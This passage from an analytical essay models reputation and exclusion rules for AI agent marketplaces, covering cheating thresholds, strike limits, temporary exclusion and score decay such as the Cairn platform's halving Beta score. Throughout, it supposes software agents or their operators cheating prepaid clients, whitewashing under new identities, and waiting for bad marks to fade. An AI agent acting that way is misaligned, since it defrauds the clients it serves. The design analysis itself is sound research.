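With a discount factor of 0.9, future fees on a unit of volume are worth 0.6, less than the 0.7 an agent can take by cheating. If re-entry costs 0.05, the threshold volume is (0.005 − 0.00054) ÷ 0.01, or about 0.45. An agent with a volume of 1 makes 0.66 by cheating and 0.60 by staying honest, so it cheats. An agent with a volume of 0.2 would make 0.10 by cheating and 0.12 by staying honest, so it stays honest, because the re-entry cost would use up much of its smaller gain from cheating.

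With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2 and cashing in is no longer profitable. At the same re-entry cost, an agent would cheat only if its volume were below the threshold of −0.08. No agent has a negative volume, so none cheat.

When re-entry costs less than (θ − f)v₀, or 0.0064, an agent that has restarted will cheat again immediately. This changes the threshold's numerator to κ − δθv₀. With free re-entry and a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is −0.00665 ÷ −0.025, or about 0.27, and agents below it cheat.

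| Discount factor | Re-entry cost | Agents that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | Volume above about 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0 | All |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | None |
| 0.95 | 0 | Volume below about 0.27 |

Only some of the cheats in the bottom row have exhausted trust. An agent that cheats and restarts under a new identity every period can expect 0.14 in total. An honest agent with a volume below about 0.12 expects less than that, so it loses nothing by abandoning its identity. An agent with a volume of 0.2 does lose about 0.10 in future income by cheating, but it cheats because it gains 0.13.

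Some of these agents have done nothing wrong. A newcomer with an excellent score of 0.9 and a depth of 0.01 has a volume of only 0.09, so it has as little to lose as an old agent with a terrible score. Clients demand dues from newcomers to address the same weakness.

A fairly small re-entry cost removes the problem in the bottom row. At a discount factor of 0.95, cheating is unprofitable at every volume once re-entry costs more than about 0.0114, which is less than a fifth of what an agent with a volume of 1 earns in one period. At a discount factor of 0.9, a much higher re-entry cost is needed to stop agents at the top of the scale from cheating. The discount factor depends partly on how busy the agent is, since Gatta and colleagues set it closer to 1 when clients arrive more often. With their fee and extractable share, the danger moves from the top of the scale to the bottom as the discount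 factor rises past about 0.914.

These thresholds depend on two strong assumptions, one of which is that every agent that cheats has to start over under a new name. If the agent instead keeps its name and a slow-moving score treats the theft as one more bad rating, the theft barely reduces its business, and cheating is profitable at every volume. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer, they likewise found that agents generally cheated over a wider range of scores and depths if they could keep part of their old reputation.

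The other assumption is that each period's rating hardly moves the score. The formula agreed closely with the full solution when each rating had a weight of 0.1%, but diverged from it at 10% and 20%. A score that hardly moves also gives an agent no reason to do good work, so the "honest" agents in the calculation, meaning those that don't run off with the money, spend nothing on quality.

Gatta and colleagues studied effort separately, in agents that never steal. For a given depth of record, agents with lower scores try at least as hard as those with higher scores, because improving a low score brings in more extra business than improving a high one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low score destroys the incentive to behave well. The discrepancy has to do with how clients learn about an agent.

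### Good news and bad news

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) studies a firm whose product is either high or low quality. The firm's reputation is the probability that buyers assign to high quality, and it sets the price they pay. Buyers can't directly see the product's quality or whether the firm is investing in it, so they learn from occasional events.

In this model, a firm's quality lasts until an occasional shock makes it obsolete. The firm has high quality afterwards only if it was investing when the shock hit. For a labelling agent, this investment might be its operator's spending on a better model or regular tests. This is a slower decision than whether to cheat one client.

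Suppose that buyers learn only from breakdowns, which happen only to low-quality products, and that one breakdown reduces a firm's reputation to zero. High quality protects a firm's reputation, so it is worth more to a firm with more reputation to lose. As a rough illustration, if a reputation is worth $40 times the probability of high quality, a breakdown costs a firm $36 when that probability is 0.9, $4 when it is 0.1, and nothing when it is zero. Only firms with reputations above some cutoff therefore invest in quality.

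Buyers expect a firm below the cutoff to let its quality decline, and this expectation lowers its reputation further. If quality becomes obsolete quickly enough, the reputation falls to zero without another breakdown. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call the region below the cutoff a "shirk-hole". A range of cutoffs can be in equilibrium at the same costs, so two firms with the same costs and reputation could behave differently because buyers expect only one of them to maintain its quality.

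The result reverses if buyers learn only from breakthroughs, which happen only to high-quality products and raise the firm's reputation to 1. In the same illustration, a breakthrough is worth $36 to a firm with a reputation of 0.1, $4 to a firm at 0.9 and nothing to a firm at 1. Firms with poor reputations invest, while firms at the top stop investing until their reputations have fallen.

Reputations in photo labelling change mostly through bad news, because clients expect correct labels and have little to report unless something goes wrong. An agent that searches software for security flaws is closer to the good-news case, since most searches find nothing and one serious discovery can establish its reputation. Exhausted trust should therefore be more common among labelling agents.

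Clients still need to report failures as well as successes. Reports of failure can leave disreputable agents with no reason to improve, but they are needed to keep reputable ones honest. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also consider the case where quality becomes obsolete so quickly that the firm is in effect choosing it afresh at every moment. Investment then disappears if buyers learn from breakthroughs, but it can survive if they learn from breakdowns. An agent makes this kind of fresh choice when it decides whether to cheat on a particular job.

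The shirk-hole is not inevitable when the news is a mixture of good and bad and neither kind is conclusive. Firms with poor reputations will invest if investment is cheap and their reputations have some chance of rising even while buyers believe they aren't investing. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call the second condition HOPE. A firm with a reputation near zero gains almost nothing from quality at first, because buyers are too sceptical to revise their opinion much. It invests for the gains it expects after its reputation has begun to rise.

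When the HOPE condition fails, firms with very low reputations stop investing. A firm just above that level has the strongest reason to invest, since one more failure could push it below. A firm therefore tries harder after one failure but gives up after repeated failures. Simulations suggest that when investment is more expensive, firms with the poorest reputations may give up even if HOPE holds.

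### Close to the exit

A firm with a poor reputation may also be about to close. *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2010) adds a running cost and lets the firm leave the market. Buyers in its main model learn from breakthroughs, so the earlier result would suggest that a firm with a poor reputation works hard, but whether it does depends on what the firm knows about itself.

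If the firm doesn't know its own quality, it stops investing as exit approaches. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn give the example of an academic who knows what she has published but is as unsure as her colleagues about her current ability. Investment can save such a firm only if, in the short time left, it raises quality and a breakthrough reveals the improvement. Buyers expect the firm to stop investing, which brings the exit closer. In the published version (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn 2022), investment rises after a breakthrough, peaks, and then falls if no other breakthrough follows.

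A firm that knows its own quality keeps investing to the end. A restaurateur, for example, can see from customers' reactions that a new menu works and cancel plans to close before any critic has written about it. The firm needs only the improvement to happen, not public news of it as well, and its incentive to invest is strongest right at the point of exit. Only low-quality firms close in this version, and their departures keep the reputation of the remaining firms from falling further, because survival is evidence of quality.

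An operator that tests its agent on sample jobs is like the restaurateur, and one that relies on public ratings is like the academic. A bad score is more likely to end the second operator's efforts. However, the firm cannot take a customer's money and deliver nothing in either version of the model. An operator that has already decided to close can do that, however well it knows its agent.

### What eBay sellers did after a complaint

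Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, assembled a panel of eBay sellers' histories to compare sales and complaints before and after a seller's first negative rating. Sales grew by 5% a week before the rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 122 a week after four weeks of growth, or 72 after four weeks of decline.

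Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect on sales. At that rate, a seller whose first negative rating came after 100 days would receive a second about 80 days later.

These are the early signs you would expect from exhausted trust. The first negative rating destroys much of what the seller has to lose. The second destroys less, so the seller has less reason to avoid it, and it comes sooner. An earlier version of the study, also called *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, derives this pattern from a model with both bad sellers and loss of effort. In that model, a seller puts in less effort after the first negative rating, so further complaints arrive faster.

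But careless sellers could produce some of the same pattern without changing their behaviour. Suppose half of all sellers upset one buyer in 50, the other half upset one in 1,000, and these rates never change. Most second complaints will be about the careless half, so the average wait between a first and second complaint will be shorter than the average wait for a first complaint among all sellers. Comparing each seller's second wait with the same seller's first removes the effect of fixed differences between sellers, because a seller who upsets one buyer in 50 can expect to wait 50 sales each time.

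Buyers might also be quicker to complain about a seller who already has a complaint. To test this, the researchers showed a student each seller's first two negative comments in random order. The student judged the second comment nastier in 51% of cases, which is no different from chance. The researchers concluded that buyers hadn't changed and that sellers were making less effort because their reputations were worth less. The test is a little indirect, since buyers might complain about smaller problems in the same tone.

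A harder objection is that a single problem may cause both the first complaint and the later ones. A seller who falls ill, or takes on more orders than they can pack, may get several complaints without having been bad to begin with or having lost the incentive to do well. Comparing the periods before and after the first complaint can't rule this out.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl's evidence that sellers behaved better once ratings became less biased is stronger on this point, because the sellers didn't cause the rule change. Lost incentive is therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the 25%, though nobody can say how much. The sellers were also far from the bottom of the scale. Many still had good records after one complaint, and a second one still harmed them somewhat.

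Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some may have decided to leave and stopped making an effort, or taken payment for goods they never meant to send. That would be cashing in if the seller had a good record, and exhausted trust if the record was already ruined. An average over all departing sellers mixes these cases, and it also includes people who left because a run of complaints had made selling unprofitable.

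These causes should be easier to separate for software agents than for eBay sellers, because an investigator can give two copies of the same agent the same job and tell one that its score is 97 and the other that its score is 41. If both do the job equally badly, lost incentive inside the program doesn't explain the bad work. But the operator may have lost its own incentive and replaced the agent's model with a cheaper one after the score fell, so the investigator would also need to compare the program with the version that earned the 97.

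## Strike limits and permanent exclusion

A marketplace can count an agent's black marks and permanently exclude it when they reach a fixed number, the strike limit, rather than gradually lowering its score. Aperjis and colleagues mention EachNet, a Chinese auction site that warned a seller each time it upheld a buyer's complaint and expelled the seller after three warnings. The rule is easy for software to apply because a client only has to compare an agent's count with the limit before hiring it.

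### The black-mark model

Aperjis and colleagues worked out how agents behave under such a limit. In each period, a client meets an agent at random, sees how many marks the agent has, and decides whether to trust it. If the client refuses, neither gains anything. If the client trusts the agent and the agent does the job properly, each gains 1. If the agent cheats, it gains 1 + x and the client loses 1. Only the agent knows x, the temptation to cheat on a given job. A labelling agent might save little by cheating when computing is cheap and a lot when it has too much work.

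After each period the agent survives with probability s, which serves as the discount factor. Otherwise a newcomer with no marks replaces it. As before, r is the chance that a betrayal goes unrecorded, and q is the chance that an honest job earns a mark.

If the strike limit is B, nobody hires an agent with B marks, so v(B), the value of having that many, is 0. An agent below the limit looks at its temptation and takes the better of two options:

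- Cheat: 1 + x + s[(1 − r)v(b + 1) + r v(b)]
- Work: 1 + s[(1 − q)v(b) + q v(b + 1)]

The value v(b) is the average of the better option over all the temptations the agent might face. Since v(B) is zero, we can solve for v(B − 1), then v(B − 2), and so on back to a blank record. The earlier formula, with s in place of δ, then gives the temptation at which an agent starts to cheat.

A client gains 1 if the agent does the work and loses 1 if it doesn't, so clients trust an agent only if it is at least 50% likely to do the work. A strike limit is workable if agents meet that standard at every number of marks below the limit.

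### The value of the last strike

In one of the paper's examples, s is 0.98, so an agent lasts 50 periods on average. Temptations are spread evenly between 0 and 30, and the record has no errors. The highest workable limit is then 10. Solving the recursion for that limit gives these values:

| Marks so far | Value of standing | Cost of one more mark | Jobs done honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226 | 16 | 52% |
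| 3 | 176 | 18 | 59% |
| 6 | 119 | 21 | 70% |
| 8 | 75 | 25 | 82% |
| 9 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Nobody hires it |

Agents become more careful as their strikes accumulate, and Aperjis and colleagues proved that this holds for any distribution of temptations. An agent with ten strikes left may well leave the market before using them all, so it is willing to use one on a fairly ordinary temptation. An agent with one strike left would lose all its future business by using it, so it would do so only for an enormous temptation, and here none is large enough.

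An agent with nine marks is the most trustworthy in the market, but a tenth mark exhausts trust in it and removes the deterrent completely. The agent would then cheat any client careless enough to hire it. This never happens in the model because every client checks the record.

The table values a blank record at 226, although an agent that never cheated would earn only 1 per job, or 50 over an average life. Most of the difference comes from the chance to cheat later, when the temptation is larger. A strike limit therefore deters small betrayals partly by encouraging agents to wait for larger ones.

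Larger temptations can therefore lead agents to cheat less often. Aperjis and colleagues illustrate this with agents that survive each period with probability 0.6. If the temptation is 1 in 40% of jobs and 2 in the rest, agents give in to every temptation of 2 and no client can trust them. If the temptation is 2 in 90% of jobs and 10 in the rest, a limit of one mark works. Agents resist the temptations of 2 because a mark would take away their chance at a 10, so they cheat only on the tenth of jobs where the temptation is 10.

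Evidence is mixed on whether people become more careful as strikes accumulate. Under California's three-strikes law, which the paper cites as a parallel, a third felony conviction brings life imprisonment, and researchers have found less criminal activity among people with earlier convictions. By contrast, *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* reports that eBay sellers received later complaints faster than the first. Aperjis and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their result, because real sellers differ from one another. The penalties also differed, since the first complaint hurt eBay sellers most, whereas under a strike limit the last one does. We can't infer much about software from either case, and the prediction that an agent will be careful with its last strike assumes that the agent or its operator can keep track of how many strikes it has left.

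### How many strikes to allow

A limit that is too high fails because exclusion is too distant to deter dishonest work. If clients allowed 11 marks in the example, an agent with a blank record would do slightly less than half its jobs honestly, and clients would refuse to hire it.

The highest workable strike limit stays the same or falls if more cheating goes unrecorded, but a few false marks can raise it. In the example, it rises from 10 to 11 if 1% of honest jobs receive a false mark, because agents know that they may lose some strikes through bad luck and are a little more reluctant to waste the others. As false marks become more common, the limit stops rising and eventually falls, and it is zero from 23% upwards. At 23%, an honest agent gets a false mark about every four jobs, so its standing isn't worth protecting.

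A limit can be workable even if clients barely break even, as they do on an agent that works honestly 52% of the time. With a limit of one mark and no errors, every agent in the example would work honestly on every job, and clients would gain the full 1 each time. Agents always prefer the highest workable limit, but clients may want a lower one. Aperjis and colleagues calculated the limits each side prefers when agents survive with probability 0.95, a tenth of betrayals go unrecorded and 1% of honest jobs receive a mark. If temptations range from 0 to 10, clients do best with a limit of one and agents with a limit of four. If the top of the range is between 49 and 82, both prefer three. Clients sometimes favour a higher limit because a strict one leaves them with fewer agents to hire.

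Aperjis and colleagues show that counting jobs as well as marks doesn't raise the highest workable limit, though it might seem fairer to allow more marks to agents that have done more work. Suppose clients tolerated one mark per 100 jobs, a 99% record. An agent with 3,000 clean jobs could cheat 30 clients in a row and still find work. In the example, it would start cheating on most jobs well before it had built up an allowance of 30 marks, so clients would have to stop trusting it. The result depends on each client caring only about its own job. A marketplace that was harmed by losing good agents might accept some bad jobs to keep them.

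### Honest agents run out of strikes

In the example with 1% false marks and a limit of 11, an agent with one strike left still resists every temptation. Every agent that reaches the limit therefore gets its final mark for a job it did honestly.

An agent that never cheats also runs out of strikes, but more slowly. If 1% of its jobs earn a false mark and the limit is three, it lasts 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 jobs on average. An eBay seller with six sales a week would take nearly a year to complete that many, while an agent that does 100 jobs an hour would take three hours. About 8% of such agents would lose their standing within the first hour, and only one in 75 would last an eight-hour day.

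Cutting the rate of false marks to 0.1% would extend the average time to exclusion to 30 hours, as would raising the limit to 30 marks at the original rate. Either change would only postpone exclusion. Erasing marks could prevent it, but in the model from *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), self-interested agents always cheat if the system clears every mark before their next deal.

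### The excluded share of a population

Whether permanent exclusion ruins a market also depends on how quickly newcomers replace lost agents. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a large population in which a steady inflow of newcomers balances departures. Its members follow what the paper calls a tolerant trigger strategy, cooperating with anyone who has fewer than K marks and never again with anyone who has reached K. A bad record is "absorbing", meaning that no later conduct can improve it.

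Such a population can settle into a steady state, in which individuals come and go but the share with each record stays the same. *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* gives the excluded share in this state as β^K, where β is the probability that an agent in good standing receives another mark before it leaves the market. The exponent is K because an agent has to collect K marks in its lifetime to be excluded.

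This formula applies to a market of labelling agents that never cheat but get a false mark on 1% of their jobs, with β = sq ÷ (1 − s(1 − q)). The table assumes 100 jobs an hour and counts excluded agents as part of the market until they would have retired.

| Expected life | In hours | Excluded with a limit of 3 | Limit that keeps exclusions below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 jobs | 0.5 | 4% | 3 |
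| 1,000 jobs | 10 | 75% | 32 |
| 10,000 jobs | 100 | 97% | 302 |

A limit of three strikes suits agents that do 50 jobs and retire, but it excludes nearly all agents that last 10,000 jobs, even though they have done nothing wrong. Clark and colleagues write that under any fixed limit, almost everyone in a population that lives long enough will have a bad record.

The limit therefore has to rise with an agent's lifetime. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, I*, choose it as a function of both expected lifetime and the error rate. Aperjis and colleagues found that patient agents can be given a higher limit, since the highest workable limit grows roughly in proportion to expected lifetime when there are false marks. If the limit were fixed instead, an honest agent that could have done a million jobs would do almost none of them before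 being excluded.

But a limit of 302 also lets an operator that doesn't care about the future cheat 302 clients before anyone turns its agent away. At 100 jobs an hour, that takes about three hours. The models exclude this case by assuming that all agents value their future equally and that everyone knows how long agents last. In a real marketplace, some agents would be built to run for years and others for an afternoon, and the marketplace would have to apply the same limit to both.

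### When both sides can cheat

The labelling client pays in advance, so only the agent can cheat. In many deals both sides can cheat, as when two agents exchange datasets and either might send a worthless one. Clark and colleagues model this case as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player again gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator now gets 1 + g, and the cooperator loses l.

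The record in the model counts how often a player has defected, but not why. A player who refuses to cooperate with a known cheat therefore gets the same mark a cheat gets for defecting. Exclusion spreads as a result, because the more players have bad records, the more marks others collect by refusing to cooperate with them.

In one example in the paper, players live for five periods on average, and their cooperation is wrongly recorded as defection 2% of the time. With a limit of one mark, the population settles with only 25% in good standing. Players cooperate only when both have a good record, which happens in just 6% of meetings. With a limit of two, the outcome depends on the population's initial records. If everyone begins with a clean record, 98.6% stay in good standing. If everyone begins with a bad one, newcomers gradually raise the share in good standing, but never above 65%.

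The two outcomes have the same rules, players and error rate, and differ only because of their history. In a market of software agents, one faulty update that put false marks on thousands of records could have the same effect, and the market might stay in the worse state long after the fix. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has observed the effect in an agent marketplace.

For long-lived players and rare errors, Clark and colleagues found an exact condition for cooperation to survive:

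g < l/(1 + l)

The share of players in good standing, μ, must lie between these two amounts. It must be larger than g, the gain from cheating, because a newcomer loses about μ in future income from its first mark, and that loss must exceed the gain.

The upper bound on μ, the share of players in good standing, comes from a player one mark short of the limit who meets an excluded player. Refusing to cooperate brings the final mark. If the player cooperates, it is cheated and loses l, but it keeps its good standing. That standing lasts until it next meets an excluded player, and is worth μ + μ² + μ³ + ..., or μ/(1 − μ). If this were more than l, the player would rather be cheated, and excluded players would no longer be shut out. So μ can't exceed l/(1 + l). If l is 2.5, at most 71% of players can be in good standing, and at least 29% are permanently excluded however rare errors are. No other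 rule with an absorbing class of bad records does better in this limiting case, including rules based on the percentage of deals in which a player defected.

More informative records remove most of the difficulty. In Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky's *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021), records that also include the partner's action allow nearly everyone to cooperate, because nobody gets a mark for defecting against a defector. Nearly everyone can also cooperate if players can decline to deal without it counting against them. A registry that logged every cancelled exchange as a failure would lose this advantage.

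Clark and colleagues also found that simple records can support nearly full cooperation if players divide time into threads. Roughly, players judge each other in a given period only by what happened in earlier periods of the same thread. With 100 threads, a player with a bad record in one loses a hundredth of its future business, and most players leave before errors have ruined many threads. This works if g is less than both l and 1. When g is 1 or more, cooperation is possible only if l is greater than g + g², and some players must then cooperate even with known cheats.

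Two-sided deals may also make reports unreliable. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) study communities that rely on victims to identify the guilty. If exclusion is permanent, a victim may do better by cheating others herself than by reporting truthfully. The threat of exclusion then supports no more cooperation than two partners could sustain alone. In *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, Ali and Miller (2022) show that this problem disappears when only one side is tempted to cheat. A strike limit therefore suits the prepaid labelling job better than the exchange of datasets, for reasons of reporting as well as exclusion.

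### What excluded agents do next

The black-mark model assumes that excluded agents sit idle until they leave the market. This is more plausible for a shopkeeper, who has to pay rent on an empty shop and will soon close, than for a program. Keeping an agent's key and listing costs an operator very little, so an excluded agent can stay listed for a long time, available to any client who doesn't check its record.

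Others leave, as eBay sellers were more likely to do when their reputations were poor. The model in the working-paper version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* allows such sellers to return under a new identity, but the data don't show how many did. In the ten-strike example, a new identity is worth 226 and the old one is worth nothing, so an operator has a clear incentive to whitewash.

An excluded agent that stays can keep earning by cheating clients who don't check its marks. Suppose one client in 16 in the ten-strike example never checks. An excluded agent gains 16 on average from cheating each of these clients, so it makes 1 per period, as much as an agent that always works honestly. Being excluded is now worth 50 to the agent instead of nothing, and the highest workable limit falls from 10 to 9. If more than about 28% of clients don't check, even a limit of one mark fails, and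 careful clients can't safely hire anybody. These figures extend the example beyond the published model, in which every client checks.

The 2021 model of Clark and colleagues has a similar ceiling. Excluded players earn 1 + g from each player who cooperates with everyone. The share of these unconditional cooperators must stay below 1/(1 + g), or below half if cheating doubles the payoff from a deal. Otherwise, newcomers would do better to cheat all their lives.

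People who have been shut out may also want revenge. In laboratory groups that could exclude their least cooperative members for a time, Solda (2018), in *Exclusion and Reintegration*, found that letting members back sooner limited retaliation. Longer exclusion made them more cooperative on their return, but only if the group hadn't chosen its length. A program has no obvious reason to bear a grudge, though its operator might. (Permanent exclusion isn't the only option in the black-mark model either, since a temporary one also works if it lasts long enough.)

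Finally, excluded agents might deal with each other. When two of them meet in Clark and colleagues' models, both cheat and neither earns anything, because another mark can't hurt them. They could do better by setting up their own registry, with fresh records to protect. Two operators who trade every day might not need a registry, since each can threaten to stop dealing with the other.

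## How fast a record should fade

Under a strike limit, false black marks eventually exclude even an agent that never cheats. Decay can prevent this by reducing the weight of old evidence over time or with new transactions, whatever the agent does. It also helps dishonest agents, since a cheat that waits for its marks to fade can return with a better score than it deserves. The rate of decay therefore matters, but designers disagree on it. Evidence loses half its weight after three days in one system proposed for AI agents in 2026, and after more than two months in another.

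### Three ways to age a record

The simplest rule is a fixed window. The score is the share of good jobs among the agent's last K jobs, and older jobs don't count.

An exponentially weighted average has no such edge. After each job, the new score is

(1 − α) × old score + α × latest rating

where the rating is 1 for a good job and 0 for a bad one. A higher α gives the latest job more weight and makes earlier jobs fade faster.

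Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score based on the beta distribution from probability theory. The system keeps two running totals, P for good feedback and N for bad. After each job it multiplies both by a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1, and then adds the new feedback. The score is

(P + 1) ÷ (P + N + 2)

so an agent with no feedback scores 0.5. If λ is 1, nothing fades, and an agent with seven good jobs and one bad one scores 0.8.

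Suppose an agent does 20 good jobs, cheats on the next one and then goes back to good work. The table gives its score out of 100 under each rule, with a window of 10 jobs, an α of 0.1 (starting from a score of 50) and a λ of either 0.9 or 1.

| Rule | After 20 good jobs | After cheating | After 9 more good jobs | After 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Weighted average | 93.9 | 84.5 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
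| Beta score, λ = 0.9 | 90.7 | 81.7 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Beta score, no forgetting | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 93.9 |

With the window, the betrayal lowers the score by 10 points until the tenth good job pushes it out. The agent can count its jobs, so it knows exactly when this will happen. The weighted average starts to recover at once and is back at its old level after nine good jobs. The Beta score with forgetting takes 22 good jobs to recover.

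Forgetting also keeps a single offence visible on a long record. If λ is 0.9, even an agent with 3,000 good jobs loses about 8 points by cheating once, because only its most recent jobs carry much weight.

### When agents change

One reason to let a record fade is that agents change. The plain Beta score counts a job from last year as much as one from this morning, because its underlying model assumes that each party succeeds with a fixed probability (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). An operator can change that probability in a minute by switching the agent to a different language model.

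Suppose an agent has long labelled 98% of photographs correctly, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that labels 60% correctly. After 50 more ratings, the weighted average will have fallen to about 60 if α is 0.1. If α is 0.01, it will still be about 83, and clients will overpay.

But the faster average is noisier. With an α of 0.1, the score of an agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so it will rank above an agent that succeeds 70% of the time in roughly one comparison in four. With an α of 0.01, that happens in about one comparison in 50. The best α for estimation therefore depends on how often agents change, and it is higher in a market where operators replace models every week than in one where they replace them every year.

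*Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets* (2025) gives the same reason for fading old ratings and uses a half-life of 25 periods in its simulations. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies decay to skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent. Because unmaintained packages gather unpatched security flaws, their trust scores fall by 1% a day, a half-life of about 69 days. After an update, the skill is evaluated again and its score is reset.

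The scores for skills fade towards zero. That makes sense for unmaintained software, but it would treat an agent that had simply had no customers as if it had failed. *ReputationChain* (2026), a design for supply chains, instead moves an idle party's score, R, towards a neutral starting value, R₀. After a time Δt, the score is

R₀ + (R − R₀) × e^(−γΔt ÷ (1 + κV))

where V is the amount of verified business the party has done, γ is the basic rate of decay, and κ sets how much a larger volume slows it. If a party with no volume loses half its distance from neutral in a week, one with κV equal to 9 takes ten weeks.

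If scores fade towards neutral, a bad agent, such as the one rated 41, could improve its score by doing nothing. Under *ReputationChain*'s rule, a large dishonest agent would have to wait longer than a small one for its score to recover, but a large agent that had just turned dishonest could also benefit from its good reputation for longer.

### Cairn

Cairn, the rating platform introduced earlier, uses a Beta score whose totals halve every three days. Chard and colleagues then shrink the result towards 0.5 if there is little evidence behind it. With μ for the Beta score, the calculation is

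c = (P + N) ÷ (P + N + 3)

final score = cμ + (1 − c) × 0.5

where c is the confidence, between 0 and 1. One completely negative rating of an unrated agent gives a μ of 1/3 and a confidence of 1/4, so the final score falls only from 0.5 to 0.458. This also limits the damage one false rating can do. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) accordingly treats the strength of shrinkage as a security setting as well as a statistical one.

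Applying the formula to agents that get 20 identical ratings in one day and none afterwards gives these scores out of 100:

| Days since the ratings | All good | All bad | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 82 | 18 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 72 | 28 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 56 | 44 | 0.29 |

By default, Cairn doesn't recommend anything with a confidence below 0.3, so even the agent with 20 perfect ratings drops out of its recommendations in just under 12 days. Meanwhile, the bad agent's score has risen from 10 to 44, although it hasn't done any good jobs.

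Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations in which agents chose, used and rated partners. Some agents always gave wrong answers, some lied about others, and some worked well for a while before turning bad. On average, the scores of unreliable but honest agents ended up within 0.017 of how often they were right. Agents that slandered everyone did little harm while they were a minority, but as they approached half the population, nearly every honest agent looked bad.

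By the end of the simulation, the scoring had caught 95% of the agents that turned bad, and it caught the rest in longer runs. But when agents chose partners in proportion to their scores, bad agents kept getting new chances. A bad agent got little work, so its record faded until another agent tried it again, the job failed, and it got another bad score.

A stricter way of choosing partners unexpectedly made the scores much worse at identifying liars. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed liars and false accusations, was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, because nobody hired doubtful agents and so there was no new evidence about them.

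That result means that decay alone may fail to bring an agent back. As bad ratings fade, the score approaches 0.5 from below and the confidence approaches zero, so the agent never passes the filter unless a client ignores the filter and hires it. If every client used that filter, the agent would be excluded permanently, even though the evidence against it had almost vanished. The result doesn't mean that clients were cheated more often, since an agent that nobody hires can't cheat anyone.

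### The shortest exclusion that deters

Decay also determines how long the punishment lasts. Aperjis and colleagues extended their black-mark model to temporary exclusion and worked out how short the exclusion can be.

Suppose clients refuse to hire an agent for T periods after each black mark and then treat its record as clean. Write v for the value of good standing. An agent that has just received a mark gets nothing for T periods and survives them with probability s^T, so its standing is worth s^T × v. As before, r is the chance that a betrayal goes unrecorded and q is the chance of a mark for honest work. The agent resists any temptation up to

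x* = s(1 − r − q)(1 − s^T)v

Clients hire only if the agent is at least 50% likely to do the work, so x* has to be at least the median temptation, m. The shortest workable exclusion sets x* equal to m.

In the running example, temptations are spread evenly between 0 and 30, s is 0.98 and the records are perfect. The median is 15. Half of temptations are larger than that, by 7.5 on average, so the option to cheat adds 3.75 to the 1 that the agent earns from an honest job. Each period in good standing is therefore worth 4.75, after subtracting the cost of any exclusion, and v is 4.75 ÷ 0.02, or 237.5. Exclusion has to satisfy

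0.98 × (1 − 0.98^T) × 237.5 ≥ 15

which gives a T of at least 3.30. Since periods are whole, the shortest exclusion is four.

With errors in the record, the general formula is

T ≥ log(1 − (1/s − 1) ÷ ((1 − r − q)A/m − q)) ÷ log s

where A is the 4.75 from before. If a fifth of betrayals go unrecorded and 5% of honest jobs earn a mark, this gives 5.70, so clients have to exclude the agent for six periods.

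Some agents are so short-lived that even permanent exclusion takes away too little future income to work. With perfect records, an agent's probability of surviving each period must be above about 0.76, which gives it an expected life of a little over four periods. With the errors described above, the probability must be above 0.84, or a little over six periods.

The shortest exclusion that deters cheating is a poor target, though. With a four-period exclusion and perfect records, agents still cheat on about 46% of jobs, and clients barely do better than break even. By the same equations, agents would work honestly on every job if the exclusion lasted 47 periods, and with perfect records none would ever have to serve it. When records contain the errors above, long exclusions also remove agents that did nothing wrong. Clients then do best with an exclusion of about 23 periods, under which agents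 do 66% of jobs honestly, compared with 51% under six periods.

To apply such a rule, clients need the date of each mark, because a count alone doesn't show whether an agent has already served its exclusion. A fixed window works if it covers at least T periods. Clients can also use a weighted average, refusing an agent until the weight of its marks falls below a chosen level. Aperjis and colleagues show that every exclusion then has the same length if the latest period has more than half the weight. With a slower average, the remaining weight of an earlier mark can lengthen the next exclusion.

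They also tried clearing marks at random. In one example with perfect records and a survival probability of 0.96, a limit of three strikes gave agents a lifetime payoff of 71.53 and clients 0.28 per period. A mechanism that punished marks only some of the time, tuned to give agents at least as much, gave clients no more than 0.087. A fixed strike limit did at least as well as random forgetting in every example they examined, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that this holds in general.

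### What an excluded agent loses by cheating again

Unlike a permanent exclusion, a temporary one gives an agent the prospect of returning, but another offence may delay that return only slightly. Suppose each new mark restarts a four-period exclusion, and a careless client hires the agent anyway. Cheating in the first excluded period adds one period to the agent's wait, while cheating in the fourth adds four. The deterrent is therefore weakest just after an offence, when the agent has the least trust left to lose, and strengthens as the exclusion runs out.

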